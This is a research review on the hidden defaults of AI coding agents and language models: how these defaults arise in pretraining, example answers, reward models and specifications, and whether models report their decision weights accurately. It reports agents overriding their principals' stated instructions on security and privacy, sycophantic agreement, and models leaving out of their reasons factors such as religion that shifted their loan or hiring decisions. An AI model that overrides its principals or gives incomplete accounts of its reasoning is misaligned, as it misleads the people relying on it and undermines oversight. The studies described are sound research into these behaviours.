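Login systems deserve more caution than caches, since a mistake can expose every user's account. Amplifying also recommends a second look at them. In one case, Fable 5 wrote its own login system because the hosted service Supabase required an account and access keys that only the user could create. The model couldn't have finished setting up Supabase by itself, so its choice doesn't show that it put simplicity ahead of security. Some of the apparent preference for custom code may reflect the difficulty of signing up for hosted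 services.

### How existing code changes the default

Agents adapt their choices to the project. Fable 5's most common answer differed between projects in 13 of the 20 categories. For email, it usually chose the delivery service Resend in the Next.js project but wrote its own mail code in the Python one. But all of these projects were nearly new, and established software contains many more clues about what its owners want.

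Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, tested how much those clues matter. They built a small Python service for managing tasks and asked agents to add an endpoint (an address where the service answers one type of request). They examined six choices where either option would pass the same tests. For example, the endpoint could return a task's ID as the number 1 or as the text "1".

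To find the defaults, the researchers removed every existing endpoint that could serve as an example. They then ran four agents, two based on Claude models and two on GPT models, 15 times for each choice. All four agents preferred the same option for each choice, and 359 of the 360 runs used it. This default was always the most direct solution, such as returning the ID as the database stored it.

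The researchers then restored six endpoints, all written with the opposite option. The agents followed the existing code in 359 of 360 runs, so a default that had looked almost fixed had almost no influence once the project contained contrary examples. But the task description told the agents to follow the existing code's conventions. The result shows that they could work out those conventions and follow the instruction, which is less surprising than if they had matched the existing code without being told to.

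The existing code closest to the new feature had the most influence on the agents' choices. Three of the existing endpoints dealt with tasks, like the new one, and three dealt with projects. When one, two or all three of the task endpoints used the alternative option, the agents adopted it in 21, 49 and 96 percent of runs, respectively. When all three project endpoints used it and the task endpoints didn't, the agents adopted it in only 4 percent of runs.

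The location of an example could matter more than the number of examples. In a test of field naming, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a single example 11 times in 15 runs when it was in the file that lists tasks. It never followed two examples in the files that create and update tasks. This may be a quirk, or it may be sensible, because listing tasks and fetching one task both read data, while creating and updating tasks change it. Zhu and colleagues didn't test why.

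Copying local code is a reasonable way to estimate what the project's owners want, but the estimate can be wrong because old code doesn't show why someone made a choice, and the reason may no longer apply. A written rule works better than leaving the agent to guess. When all six endpoints contradicted the desired option, the agents never adopted it without guidance. They adopted it in 38 of 60 runs when given a code example, and in 59 of 60 when given a sentence stating the rule and its priority over existing code. In four open-source projects, a rule in the agent's instruction file raised the number of successful runs from 0 to 117 out of 120.

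These patterns are defaults, since the agents abandon them when told to. Little is at stake in these choices, so an agent's preference for numeric IDs doesn't show how much speed it would give up to make code easier to read.

Developers often give the agent no rule for more important trade-offs. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 instruction files that developers had written for coding agents. About 76 percent explained how to run tests, but only 14.8 percent gave security requirements and 14.5 percent performance requirements.

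#### Libraries in real projects

Agents similarly rely on what is already there when they contribute to public projects. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2026) analysed 26,760 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). Agents imported a library, a package of reusable code, in 29.5 percent of them, but added a new library to the project's dependencies in only 1.3 percent.

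This could be a preference for the project's existing tools, but Twist and Zhang point out that agents often have trouble installing packages. There is also no comparison with human developers, and many changes may not have needed a new dependency. The count may be too low, because the researchers found new dependencies in only 9 of 7,480 pull requests in JavaScript and TypeScript, whose developers rely heavily on small packages.

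When agents did add a dependency, they specified its version 75 percent of the time. This helps prevent a later release from breaking the project, and nothing suggests that users had to ask for it.

The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries, far more variety than in earlier tests without an existing project. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) found that models from 2024 and earlier used NumPy, a library for numerical work, in 192 of 305 tasks whose reference solutions didn't use it. The prompt told them to use an external library, but other wordings gave similar results. When the same models started projects that needed high performance, they used Python in 58 percent of cases and never used Rust, a much faster language. In an existing project, the language has usually been chosen before the agent begins.

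### Telling a preference from a lack of skill

An agent that writes slow or untidy code may have prioritized quick delivery, or it may have been unable to do better. One way to tell is to repeat the request with the missing priority stated. If the code improves, the first version probably reflected a default; if not, the agent more likely lacked the ability.

In *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code*, Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-Reasoner and GPT-4o try to fix 300 real faults in Python projects, then compared the models' fixes with human ones for the 17 faults that all three models fixed correctly. An automatic checker found more than 400 maintainability issues in each model's set of fixes and 30 in the human set. Sun and colleagues infer that the agents prioritized passing the tests over quality.

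The published results for individual tasks cast doubt on that inference. A single task accounts for between 386 and 392 of each model's issues. On the other 16 tasks combined, each model had between 30 and 39 issues, about as many as the human programmers had on all 17. The models clearly did badly on one task, but this isn't evidence that they generally disregard maintainability.

The researchers then showed each model its own fix with the issues the checker had flagged and asked for a more maintainable version. Among the 39 new versions that still worked, 7 had fewer issues than the original, 29 had the same number and 3 had more. The models may have lacked the skill to do better, but most of the original fixes had only two issues, so there was little to improve.

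When GPT-4o was asked for faster code, test times fell on all ten tasks that it still solved, but memory use rose sharply, in one case from 21 to 177 megabytes. This is also doubtful evidence of a trade-off, and a change in the measuring conditions seems a likelier explanation. Asking for maintainable code reduced test times by about as much, and memory use after the request for speed was between 168 and 223 megabytes on all ten tasks, however little the original code had used.

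#### Building on an agent's code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, measured maintainability by how the code affected later work. They removed the contents of selected functions from real projects, had agents rewrite them, and kept only the versions that passed the existing tests. An agent then attempted a further task, starting from either the agent-written version or the original human one.

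Agents did worse when building on agent-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and better in three. The largest drop was in GLM 4.7's success rate, which fell from 45.2 to 32.0 percent. Each model attempted each task only once under each condition, so the smaller differences could easily be chance, but the overall direction is fairly convincing.

Standard measures of code complexity mostly failed to explain the gap. The clearest difference between the agents' code and the human code was in how they checked inputs and handled errors. For example, an agent's code might return an empty value where the human code reported an error. This looks like an unstated priority to keep the program running, even if that hides a fault. But a model acting as judge linked only about a fifth of the failures it examined to such differences, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

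Tests often can't detect these problems. In an example from *Needle in the Repo* (2026), two versions of an addition function pass every test, but one needs a new definition for each type of value it supports. The study found that agents struggled most with problems involving a project's overall structure.

Stating the priority doesn't always help. *SWE-NFI* (2026) tested agents on tasks that asked only for improvements to qualities other than function, and performance still varied substantially between kinds of improvement. Agents using one of the tested frameworks had major difficulty keeping existing features working. Because the tasks stated the goal, these failures point to limits in ability.

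Data from public projects are more reassuring. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents with 4,027 from people. Within 90 days, projects had reversed 6.1 percent of the changes they accepted from Codex, 11.5 percent of those from people and 14.5 percent of those from Devin, another agent. No agent's changes needed more follow-up work per line than people's changes did. Possible security weaknesses appeared in 2.9 percent of the agents' pull requests and 4.6 percent of people's.

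These results are compatible with the experiment by Patel and colleagues. In public projects, people decide which tasks to give an agent and which of its changes to accept, so agents may get easier work and their worst code may be rejected. The measure of follow-up work also favours large changes, because it counts later edits to one file and divides by the size of the whole change. The experiment is better evidence of what agents write when the task is the same, while Kraishan's data, which end in July 2025, better reflect what projects experienced.

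### Security against convenience

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on three conflicts, including the cached login check. The researchers used an instruction file to tell the agent either to favour efficiency by relying on a stored login result or to favour security by checking the login again before sensitive operations. They sometimes added code comments arguing against the instruction. Each agent worked through 12 requests, and the researchers ran each version ten times.

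When comments argued for security, GPT-5 mini increasingly ignored the instruction to favour efficiency, and by the ninth request it did so in every run. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke either instruction. When privacy conflicted with keeping data useful, GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 often anonymised user records despite an instruction to keep them intact, but almost never kept records intact when told to anonymise them. Grok sometimes stopped anonymising records when comments stressed the value of complete data.

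Because the instruction file stated a priority, this experiment doesn't measure defaults directly. It suggests that some models give security and privacy enough weight to override a principal's stated wishes. But some comments were presented as coming from security reviewers or as reporting a legal problem, and a careful human programmer might also reconsider after reading them. A legal warning is a better reason to depart from an instruction than a complaint about lost accuracy, so part of the asymmetry may reflect good judgment.

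Some violations may not have been choices. When the instruction file told agents to write passwords directly into the code for convenience, GPT-5 mini and Grok increasingly failed to do so, even without any comments arguing against it. A second check found no signs that the agents had planned to disobey, and Saebo and colleagues suggest that the agents may simply have failed to follow the instruction. The violations are therefore not clear evidence of a commitment to security.

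## Where the defaults come from

A default can enter a model at any stage of its development. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. Its developer then trains it on example answers, and then on judgements of which of two answers is better. Often a second model, called a *reward model*, learns to imitate those judgements and scores the first model's answers during training. A model specification can shape both the examples and the judgements. Finally, the company that deploys the model gives it tools and a *system prompt*, standing instructions that users usually don't see.

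To find out which stage causes a default, researchers have to change one stage and keep the others the same. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 do this, mostly with small open-weight models. They measure political opinions, word choice, tact or flattery, and none traces where a model's weighting of price or reliability comes from. They can show how a priority gets into a model, but they can't explain why GPT-4.1, for example, would pay 67 percent more for a rating a tenth of a star higher.

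### Pretraining text

Pretraining could create a default that nobody intended. If buying guides praise reliable vendors more often than cheap ones, a model trained to predict those guides will tend to recommend reliable vendors. Such a default should be visible before post-training begins. Two models with different pretraining should also keep different defaults after identical post-training.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares the probabilities that Meta's Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma 2 gave to different nouns when asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma did, while Gemma ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher. The same difference appeared in versions with no post-training, so post-training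 can't be its only source. However, these preferences between words may not carry over to practical decisions such as choosing a supplier.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured something closer to a weight in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. They had models choose what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake, and explained the choices with a weighted sum like the one for the vendors, with honesty and kindness among the attributes. They then trained eight versions, one for each combination of two starting models, two sets of judgements and two training methods. The starting model seemed to affect the final weights more than the judgements or the method did, and the weights shifted most in the first quarter of training.

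However, the developers had already post-trained both starting models. The experiment suggests that early influences last, but it can't show whether they came from the pretraining text or from the developers' example answers.

### Example answers

A model can pick up a priority by imitating the example answers it is trained on. If most of them recommend the safer option, the model learns to recommend it too. Researchers can test this by training copies of one pretrained model on different sets of examples.

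In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained four Llama and Qwen models on two popular datasets. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains synthetic tasks and answers. Among examples related to the study's topics, 72.3 percent in WildChat took a neutral position, while 67 percent in Alpaca took a supportive one. The trained models took on the same leanings. On immigration, training on WildChat raised one Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first 9 percent of training. Training on Alpaca raised it by only 1 point and made supportive answers 15 points more likely.

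People use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so the opinions are a side effect. A model could learn to prioritize price in the same way, from examples that someone wrote to show what a clear recommendation looks like.

A small imbalance in the training examples can become a larger one in the model's answers. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions that most people in one group of Americans answered differently from most people in another, such as Democrats and Republicans. They built 11 training sets, raising one group's share of the answers from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten percentage points. When the trained models answered directly, their answers to the questions covered in training were more lopsided than those in the training set.

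Some exaggeration is unsurprising, because a model that always gives its most likely answer turns a 60 percent majority into 100 percent. But Liu and colleagues also found exaggeration in the probabilities the models assigned across all the possible answers. The exaggeration largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, although they still favoured whichever group had supplied more of the training answers.

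Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* provides the best evidence from commercial models. The researchers took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and trained them only on example answers. On tests of refusals, cheating and ethical dilemmas, the resulting models behaved much like the finished products. This suggests that later stages of training added little to these behaviours, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the examples from that of pretraining. The researchers warn against assuming the same of other developers' models.

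Finding the responsible examples may be difficult. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, a follow-up from Google DeepMind, reports that removing the examples that display an unwanted trait often fails to remove the trait. One possible reason is that training on some values can change behaviour that reflects others, which is the subject of *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026). A developer who deleted every example that recommended an expensive vendor might still get a model that prefers them.

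### How an annotator's choice settles a conflict

The judgements come after the example answers. An *annotator*, either a person or another model, sees two answers and says which is better. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, study how much freedom the annotator has in this choice when also given a list of principles to follow.

Suppose the principles are "keep costs down" and "protect the user's health", and a user asks how to remove old paint from a window frame. One answer is to sand it off with $10 of sandpaper. The other is to buy a $40 lead test first, because dust from lead paint is poisonous. The first answer is cheaper and the second is safer, so the principles *conflict*. The annotator has to pick one answer, and in doing so decides which principle takes priority.

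If the lead test were free, only the health principle would favour one answer over the other. Buyl and colleagues call this *consensus*, meaning that at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other. If both answers recommended the test in slightly different words, neither principle would favour either answer. This is *indifference*, and the annotator can choose for any reason.

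Buyl and colleagues turn annotators' repeated choices into weights. They use a logistic formula, like the one used earlier to estimate a model's weights, to find the gap between two principles' weights that best predicts the choices. Suppose annotators see 100 conflicts between cost and health and choose the healthier answer 80 times. The odds are 4 to 1, so health's weight exceeds cost's by ln 4, or about 1.39. If annotators also favor cost over a third principle, brevity, in 60 percent of the conflicts between those two, cost's weight exceeds brevity's by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Health's weight then exceeds brevity's by ln 6, or about 1.79, which predicts that annotators will favor health in 86 percent of conflicts between health and brevity.

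No single annotator needs to hold these weights. The 80–20 split could come from 80 people who always put health first and 20 who always put cost first. Because the labels record only which answer was better, they also don't show how much anyone would pay for safety. The annotators might have chosen differently if the test had cost $400.

#### How far people and models diverged

Buyl and colleagues applied this method to two public sets of human judgements about safety, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. They took 21 seed principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that asked the public what rules a chatbot should follow, and used GPT-4o to decide which answer in each pair each principle favoured. The principles conflicted on between 15 and 20 percent of the pairs. When the principles agreed, the human annotators still chose the other answer in 28.9 percent of HH-RLHF cases and 14.4 percent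 of PKU-SafeRLHF cases. The researchers call these choices arbitrary. That may be unfair, because the annotators weren't working from these 21 principles and GPT-4o may have misjudged some of the answers.

The next table compares how different annotators ranked the principles. Each figure is the percentage of pairs of principles that an annotator put in the opposite order from the ranking implied by the general human judgements. Identical rankings would score 0, and unrelated ones about 50.

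| Annotator | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| People asked which answer was more helpful | – | 25.6 |
| People asked which answer was safer | – | 32.1 |
| Two reward models trained on the same dataset | 14.3 and 20.5 | 15.9 and 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | 35.1 | 25.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.6 | 22.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.8 | 16.1 |
| Llama-3 8B, trained with a reward model | 71.2 | 51.9 |

The reward models reproduced the human priorities fairly well, and the language models generally did worse. But asking people which answer was more helpful, instead of which was better overall, changed the ranking about as much as replacing those people with GPT-4o.

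Buyl and colleagues suggest that training with a reward model may not pass human priorities on to a language model. The Llama result is weak evidence for this. On HH-RLHF, Llama went against the consensus about two-thirds of the time, worse than chance, so it may have been bad at comparing answers. The researchers had also trained it to write answers, not to judge them.

Most choices between vendors would probably count as indifference, since principles such as "avoid racism" don't determine how much punctuality matters. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, points out that the priority could then come from the annotators' instructions, a tie-breaking rule or the way a developer combines several people's votes. The final labels don't show which of these determined the priority.

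### From judgements to behaviour

How much a set of judgements changes a model depends on the model's starting point and the strength of the training. Christian and colleagues give the standard formula for the result of training with a reward model. For a choice between two answers, it reduces to

new odds = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

Here the odds are the probability of the safer answer divided by that of the cheaper one, the reward gap is how much higher the safer answer scores, and β is the strength of the training. A reward model that has learned the annotators' 80–20 split scores the safer answer 1.39 higher. When β is 1, this multiplies the odds by 4. A model that gave the safer answer half the time now gives it 80 percent of the time, and one that gave it 20 percent of the time now gives it 50 percent of the time. When β is 3, the odds are multiplied by 64, and the two models give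 the safer answer 98 and 94 percent of the time.

Real training only approximates this formula, but the example shows that the same judgements can produce no preference in one model and a nearly fixed rule in another.

Researchers can isolate the effect of the judgements by keeping the same starting model and reversing the labels. Bhatia and colleagues did this after finding that two widely used sets of judgements had mostly changed their models' opinions very little, although one training method made support for climate action 27 points more likely. The effect was probably small because the better and worse answers in these datasets differed mainly in style.

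The researchers then created 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it, and trained models with labels favouring either side. Training directly on the comparisons strongly amplified an opinion the model already held when the labels favoured it, but only partly reversed the opinion when they favoured the opposite side. Training with a reward model left opinions on immigration almost unchanged in both cases, probably because this method penalises a model for moving away from its starting point.

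Annotators can teach a model a priority only if the answers they compare differ in the relevant attribute. If both answers recommend the cheapest vendor, choosing between them teaches the model nothing about price.

An existing default can also persist through balanced training. Liu and colleagues trained politically one-sided models directly on an even mix of comparisons, and the models' political preference changed little. But further training on an even mix of example answers removed it.

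#### Reward models and AI judges

Reward models also inherit priorities from the language models that developers usually build them from. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same set of about 77,000 judgements, with identical settings. The two differed in how they scored achievement words relative to relationship words, and this gap narrowed early in training but never closed. In other runs, it took roughly 100,000 judgements to overcome most of the difference, and reward models built from Qwen still differed from the other two after that many. Since only the starting model varied, this is good causal evidence that a reward model reflects more than annotators' preferences.

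When an AI judge replaces the annotators, its scoring instructions become another possible source of defaults. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this for *sycophancy* in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, defining it as agreeing with a user when the situation calls for correction. They trained a small Llama model with judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as empathy. After 1,000 training steps, emphasising the value raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points compared with playing it down.

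The researchers had picked values because they seemed likely to cause sycophancy, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The result shows that a well-meant scoring rule can create an unintended tendency, but not how often this happens. A rule that rewards thoroughness could conceivably lead a model to recommend more expensive options in the same way.

### Written principles

A model specification can influence the examples, the judgements and the scoring rules, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs. One solution is to vary the principles while keeping the examples identical.

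*Model Spec Midtraining*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog, describes an experiment in which two models trained on documents about different specifications after pretraining. One specification explained a set of cheese preferences by affordability, and the other explained them by pro-American values. Both models then trained on the same examples of cheese preferences, but each generalised to the value that its own documents had used to explain them.

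This is the closest any of these studies comes to a purchasing priority. It suggests that examples alone don't determine a default, because a model can also learn a reason for them from elsewhere. It doesn't show that documents are more powerful than examples, which is difficult to test fairly. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), for instance, one model was trained on documents containing 5.12 million *tokens*, or word fragments, while the other was trained on example answers containing about 0.19 million relevant tokens.

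#### A stress test of model specifications

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for places where specifications leave open which value takes priority. They took 3,307 values that an earlier study had found in Claude's conversations, then used AI models to write requests that each set two of those values against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs.

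The researchers generated over 300,000 such scenarios and gave them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Another model scored how strongly each answer favoured or opposed each value. At least two models differed significantly in more than 220,000 of them, and most of the models disagreed substantially with one another in more than 70,000.

Models from the same developer often had similar priorities. Claude models expressed ethical responsibility more often than others, Gemini expressed emotional depth more often, and OpenAI's models expressed efficiency more often. Some models expressed business effectiveness, probably the most relevant value for choosing a supplier, 4.5 times as often as others, but with no clear pattern by developer. Zhang and colleagues say the differences between developers could come from pretraining data, post-training data or the specifications.

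They then had three AI judges compare the answers of five OpenAI models with OpenAI's published specification. In a random sample of scenarios, the judges flagged all five answers as violating or possibly violating the specification 1.1 percent of the time. Where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, the rate was 5.1 percent, almost five times as high. It increased more than 13 times, from 0.7 percent in the scenarios with the least disagreement to 9.7 percent in those with the most. The paper's headline figure of 5 to 13 times refers to cases in which every model failed, not to violations in general.

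Zhang and colleagues argue that contradictions and gaps in the specification cause both the disagreement and the violations. Their examples make this plausible, but a difficult request could produce both even if the specification were clear. The judges agreed only 68 to 77 percent of the time, which could mean that the specification is ambiguous or that the judges are unreliable. To test the causal claim, researchers could rewrite an unclear passage, train a new copy of the model on the revision, and check whether the disagreement shrinks.

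The study bears only indirectly on silent defaults, because its scenarios made the conflict between values explicit, and many also pushed the model towards one side. A request like "Which vendor should we use?" does neither, so a model may answer it without treating it as a conflict.

### Deployment

The influence of a system prompt is the easiest to test because researchers can change the prompt without retraining the model. Murthy and colleagues told commercial models to be informative, to make someone feel good, or to do both. The weight the models gave to honesty and kindness shifted in the expected direction, and by more than it did for people given the same goals. Similarly, in the shopping experiments, one sentence about the user could make a model ignore everything else.

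Information about the user can also change a model's priorities, even without an instruction. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Adding a conversation with a different person also raised it, while adding a long analytical text lowered it slightly. Some of the effect therefore seems to come from personal context in general rather than from details about the particular user.

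The effect of deployment can't be compared with the 2.95-point effect of the judge's scoring rules to decide which matters more, because the two figures come from different models and the scoring-rule figure depends on how long the training lasted.

How easily a prompt can override a default may depend on the model's training history. Liu and colleagues compared Llama models that all ended up roughly neutral between Democratic and Republican answers. They told each model to ignore its earlier instructions and give the opposite side's answer. Models that had been neutral since the first stage of training switched in 58 percent of the relevant cases, compared with only 5 to 7 percent for models that had a clear leaning until a second stage removed it.

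### Why coding agents favour certain tools

Ong's *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack* attributes the choices that Amplifying recorded in its study of Claude Code mainly to training data, because models favour the tools that appear most often in the code and tutorials they learned from. Ong also points to the software already installed on a machine, which makes some tools easier to use, and to the instructions and documentation that vendors publish for agents.

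This hypothesis is reasonable, and some evidence supports it. Claude Code's system prompt names no web framework or database, so it doesn't directly determine which one the agent chooses. Rewording a request left the choice of tool unchanged about 76 percent of the time. Newer models also chose newer tools more often. Opus 4.6, for example, chose the database library Drizzle in all 29 relevant answers.

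However, none of this isolates the effect of training data. Stable choices across different wordings show that the wording isn't the main cause, but the preference could equally come from example answers or a reward model. The system prompt's instruction never to assume that a library is available could also encourage the agent to write its own code. Running the same tasks without that instruction would show whether it does.

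Ong acknowledges that Amplifying hasn't isolated the effect of the installed software. It also hasn't measured the feedback loop that Ong proposes, in which agents recommend popular tools, developers adopt them and the resulting code trains the next generation of agents.

The comparison between model generations has the same weakness. The two Claude models may have made such similar choices because of similar example answers, reward models or coding exercises rather than similar pretraining text.

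One model may also have helped train the other. Liu and colleagues had politically slanted models answer questions from standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models acquired some of the slant, although none of the questions asked for an opinion. A preference for a tool could spread from one model to another in the same way, even if neither had seen more tutorials about it.

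Researchers could test the training-data hypothesis directly by training two copies of an open-weight model on the same text, except that one copy's text would contain many more projects using a particular tool. They would then give both copies identical post-training and the same request on an empty project. Testing the effect of installed software takes much less compute, since it only requires running one agent on the same project with and without the tool installed.

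## Whether a model can report the weights it used

Most people who ask a model to choose a vendor can't retrain it or test it on hundreds of invented choices, but they can ask why it picked Vendor 2. Suppose it answers that punctuality mattered more than price. That answer helps the buyer only if the model gave punctuality more weight when it chose. If it picked Vendor 2 because of its place in the list, the buyer will trust the advice for a reason that played no part in the choice.

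An attribute's *reported weight* is the weight a model says it gave that attribute. A report is false if the model says punctuality influenced its choice when it didn't. It is incomplete if punctuality did influence the choice but the model omits another influence, such as list order. If the model composes a justification after choosing, the justification may still be true, but it is weak evidence of what influenced the choice if the model could have defended Vendor 1 just as fluently.

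To check a report, researchers need to know the actual weights, which they estimate from choices.

### Reporting weights that nobody could guess

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Self-Interpretability*. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Each character made one kind of decision, so Macbeth always chose between condos and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, and the character always took the option with the higher weighted sum. The models trained on 50 choices by each character but never saw the weights.

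Each model then made 50 new choices per character, from which the researchers estimated its weights by logistic regression. The estimates correlated with the random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, so the training had largely worked. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they show no such pattern.) The researchers then asked each model to imagine choosing for a character and to report only how heavily it was weighting each attribute, and they averaged ten reports per character.

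The reported weights correlated with the weights behind the choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini.

Because the weights were random, the models couldn't rely on common preferences to guess them. Most people like high ceilings, so a model could otherwise report that ceiling height counted in a condo's favour without any information about its own choices. In this experiment, Macbeth was just as likely to want low ceilings. Before the special training, the models gave reports that correlated with the trained models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result. The models also couldn't infer the weights from their earlier answers, because each report came in a fresh conversation.

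Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. They also tested reports about 100 new characters whose choices had never appeared in training, so the models had to rely on their own ideas about, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. The table shows the correlations between reported and estimated weights.

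| Weights | GPT-4o, before and after training to report | GPT-4o mini, before and after training to report |
|---|---|---|
| Instilled at random | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.50 → 0.75 |
| The model's own | 0.46 → 0.71 | 0.40 → 0.70 |

The trained models came close to the best result that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people, about 0.80.

The bottom row is closest to the defaults a buyer would want to know about, but in that row a model could again guess its weights. It might choose high ceilings because most people like them, and report a high weight for the same reason, without any access to how it chose. The improvement after training is harder to explain by guessing, since the training examples contained only random weights. Some of that improvement may come from practice in using the scale.

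Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training the models on the choices may also have taught them to give matching reports. A buyer needs only an accurate report, however the model arrives at it. But if the accuracy is a side effect of this training, it might not extend to defaults that a model acquired in other ways.

### What a correlation of 0.46 leaves unexplained

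Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line prediction accounts for. At a correlation of 0.46, GPT-4o's reports account for about 21 percent of the variation in the weights it used. At 0.71, the reports account for about half. Some of the unexplained variation comes from error in the researchers' estimates, so the reports may be somewhat more accurate than these figures suggest.

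In another respect, the correlations make the reports look better than they are. Suppose the true weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, and a model reports only +1 or −1 for each attribute. If it always gets the direction right, its reports will correlate with the weights at 0.87, even though they give no information about size. If it gets the direction right 81 percent of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the size of the weights, the correlation will still be 0.54.

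The models may well have been able to report more than the direction of each weight, but the correlation alone can't establish this. For the vendors, the direction is obvious, because every buyer prefers a lower price and fewer late deliveries. The company needs to know whether the model treats a percentage point of punctuality as worth more or less than $1,875, and a report could get that wrong even if it correlated quite well with the model's weights.

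### The reasons newer models give for a recommendation

*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026) tested models' stated reasons in a more ordinary setting. Twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each made about 3,000 choices between five invented hotels, giving a one- or two-sentence reason. The researchers varied the hotels' attributes independently, then compared how often a model's reasons mentioned each attribute with how strongly that attribute affected its choices.

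The two rankings broadly agreed. Their rank correlation, which compares only the order of the attributes, ranged from 0.59 to 0.85 across models, with a median of about 0.69. Guest rating and price together made up about 70 percent of the total influence on the choices.

Some attributes appeared in the models' reasons more or less often than their influence would suggest. The number of reviews accounted for 9.4 percent of the influence but rarely appeared in the reasons. List position accounted for 4.1 percent and appeared in at most 0.7 percent of the reasons. Whether a hotel belonged to a chain accounted for only 2.0 percent, yet it appeared in 55 percent of one model's reasons.

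These influence figures are averages across the models, which makes the mismatches hard to interpret. Position had almost no effect on most of the models' choices, so they were accurate in leaving it out. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which favored the first hotel by about 26 percentage points and so omitted a large effect. The model that kept mentioning chains may also have given them more weight than the average model did.

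The models had to name a hotel before giving the reason, so the written reason couldn't have influenced the choice. When Baig and colleagues asked for the reason first, no attribute's effect on the choice changed by more than 0.8 percentage points.

Even an accurate reason in this format omits the weight given to each factor. "It has a high rating at a fair price" correctly identifies the two strongest influences, but it doesn't tell the traveller that, on average, these models treat a 4.7-star hotel as worth about $126 more a night than a 3.9-star one.

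### Factors that shift decisions without appearing in the reasons

An incomplete report is hard to catch because the reader doesn't know what is missing. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic search for such omissions. Seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, decided whether to interview job candidates, approve loans or admit students, and wrote out their reasoning.

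Another model read a few sample applications and proposed factors that might matter. For each factor, the system made two versions of many applications, for example one with the applicant in a majority religion and one with the applicant in a minority religion. The system flagged a factor if it shifted decisions in one direction more than chance would explain and the model being tested cited it as a reason in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed. The researchers call these factors "unverbalized biases", using "bias" for any systematic shift, fair or unfair.

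Most effects were between about 3 and 5 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans 3.7 points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, and cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the cases where its decision changed. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it rejected one because of the applicant's debt relative to income and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. A loan officer who read either reply alone would probably find it reasonable.

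That pair doesn't prove that religion changed this particular decision. The model answered each version only once, and a decision can flip by chance or because of a small change in wording. The evidence for an effect of religion is the average over 2,500 applications.

Some factors were not demographic. QwQ-32B invited candidates with better Spanish to interview 4 points more often, although the job description didn't mention languages. Two Gemma models approved formally written loan applications 3 to 4 points more often. A lender might defend this preference, but only if it knew the models had it.

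#### Why this is not universal concealment

The search kept only the factors that models left out. In the hiring task, it discarded factors such as international experience and how close the candidate lived, because models often cited them. In the loan decisions, it flagged religion only for Claude Sonnet 4, because the other six models cited it too often. The study therefore shows that every model omitted something, but not what share of their reasons were incomplete.

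The models also varied greatly in how often their replies mentioned a factor. One factor related to race came up in 67.5 percent of Grok 4.1 Fast's replies to the original applications, compared with 6 percent of GPT-4.1's. The search found no hidden factors for Grok in university admissions.

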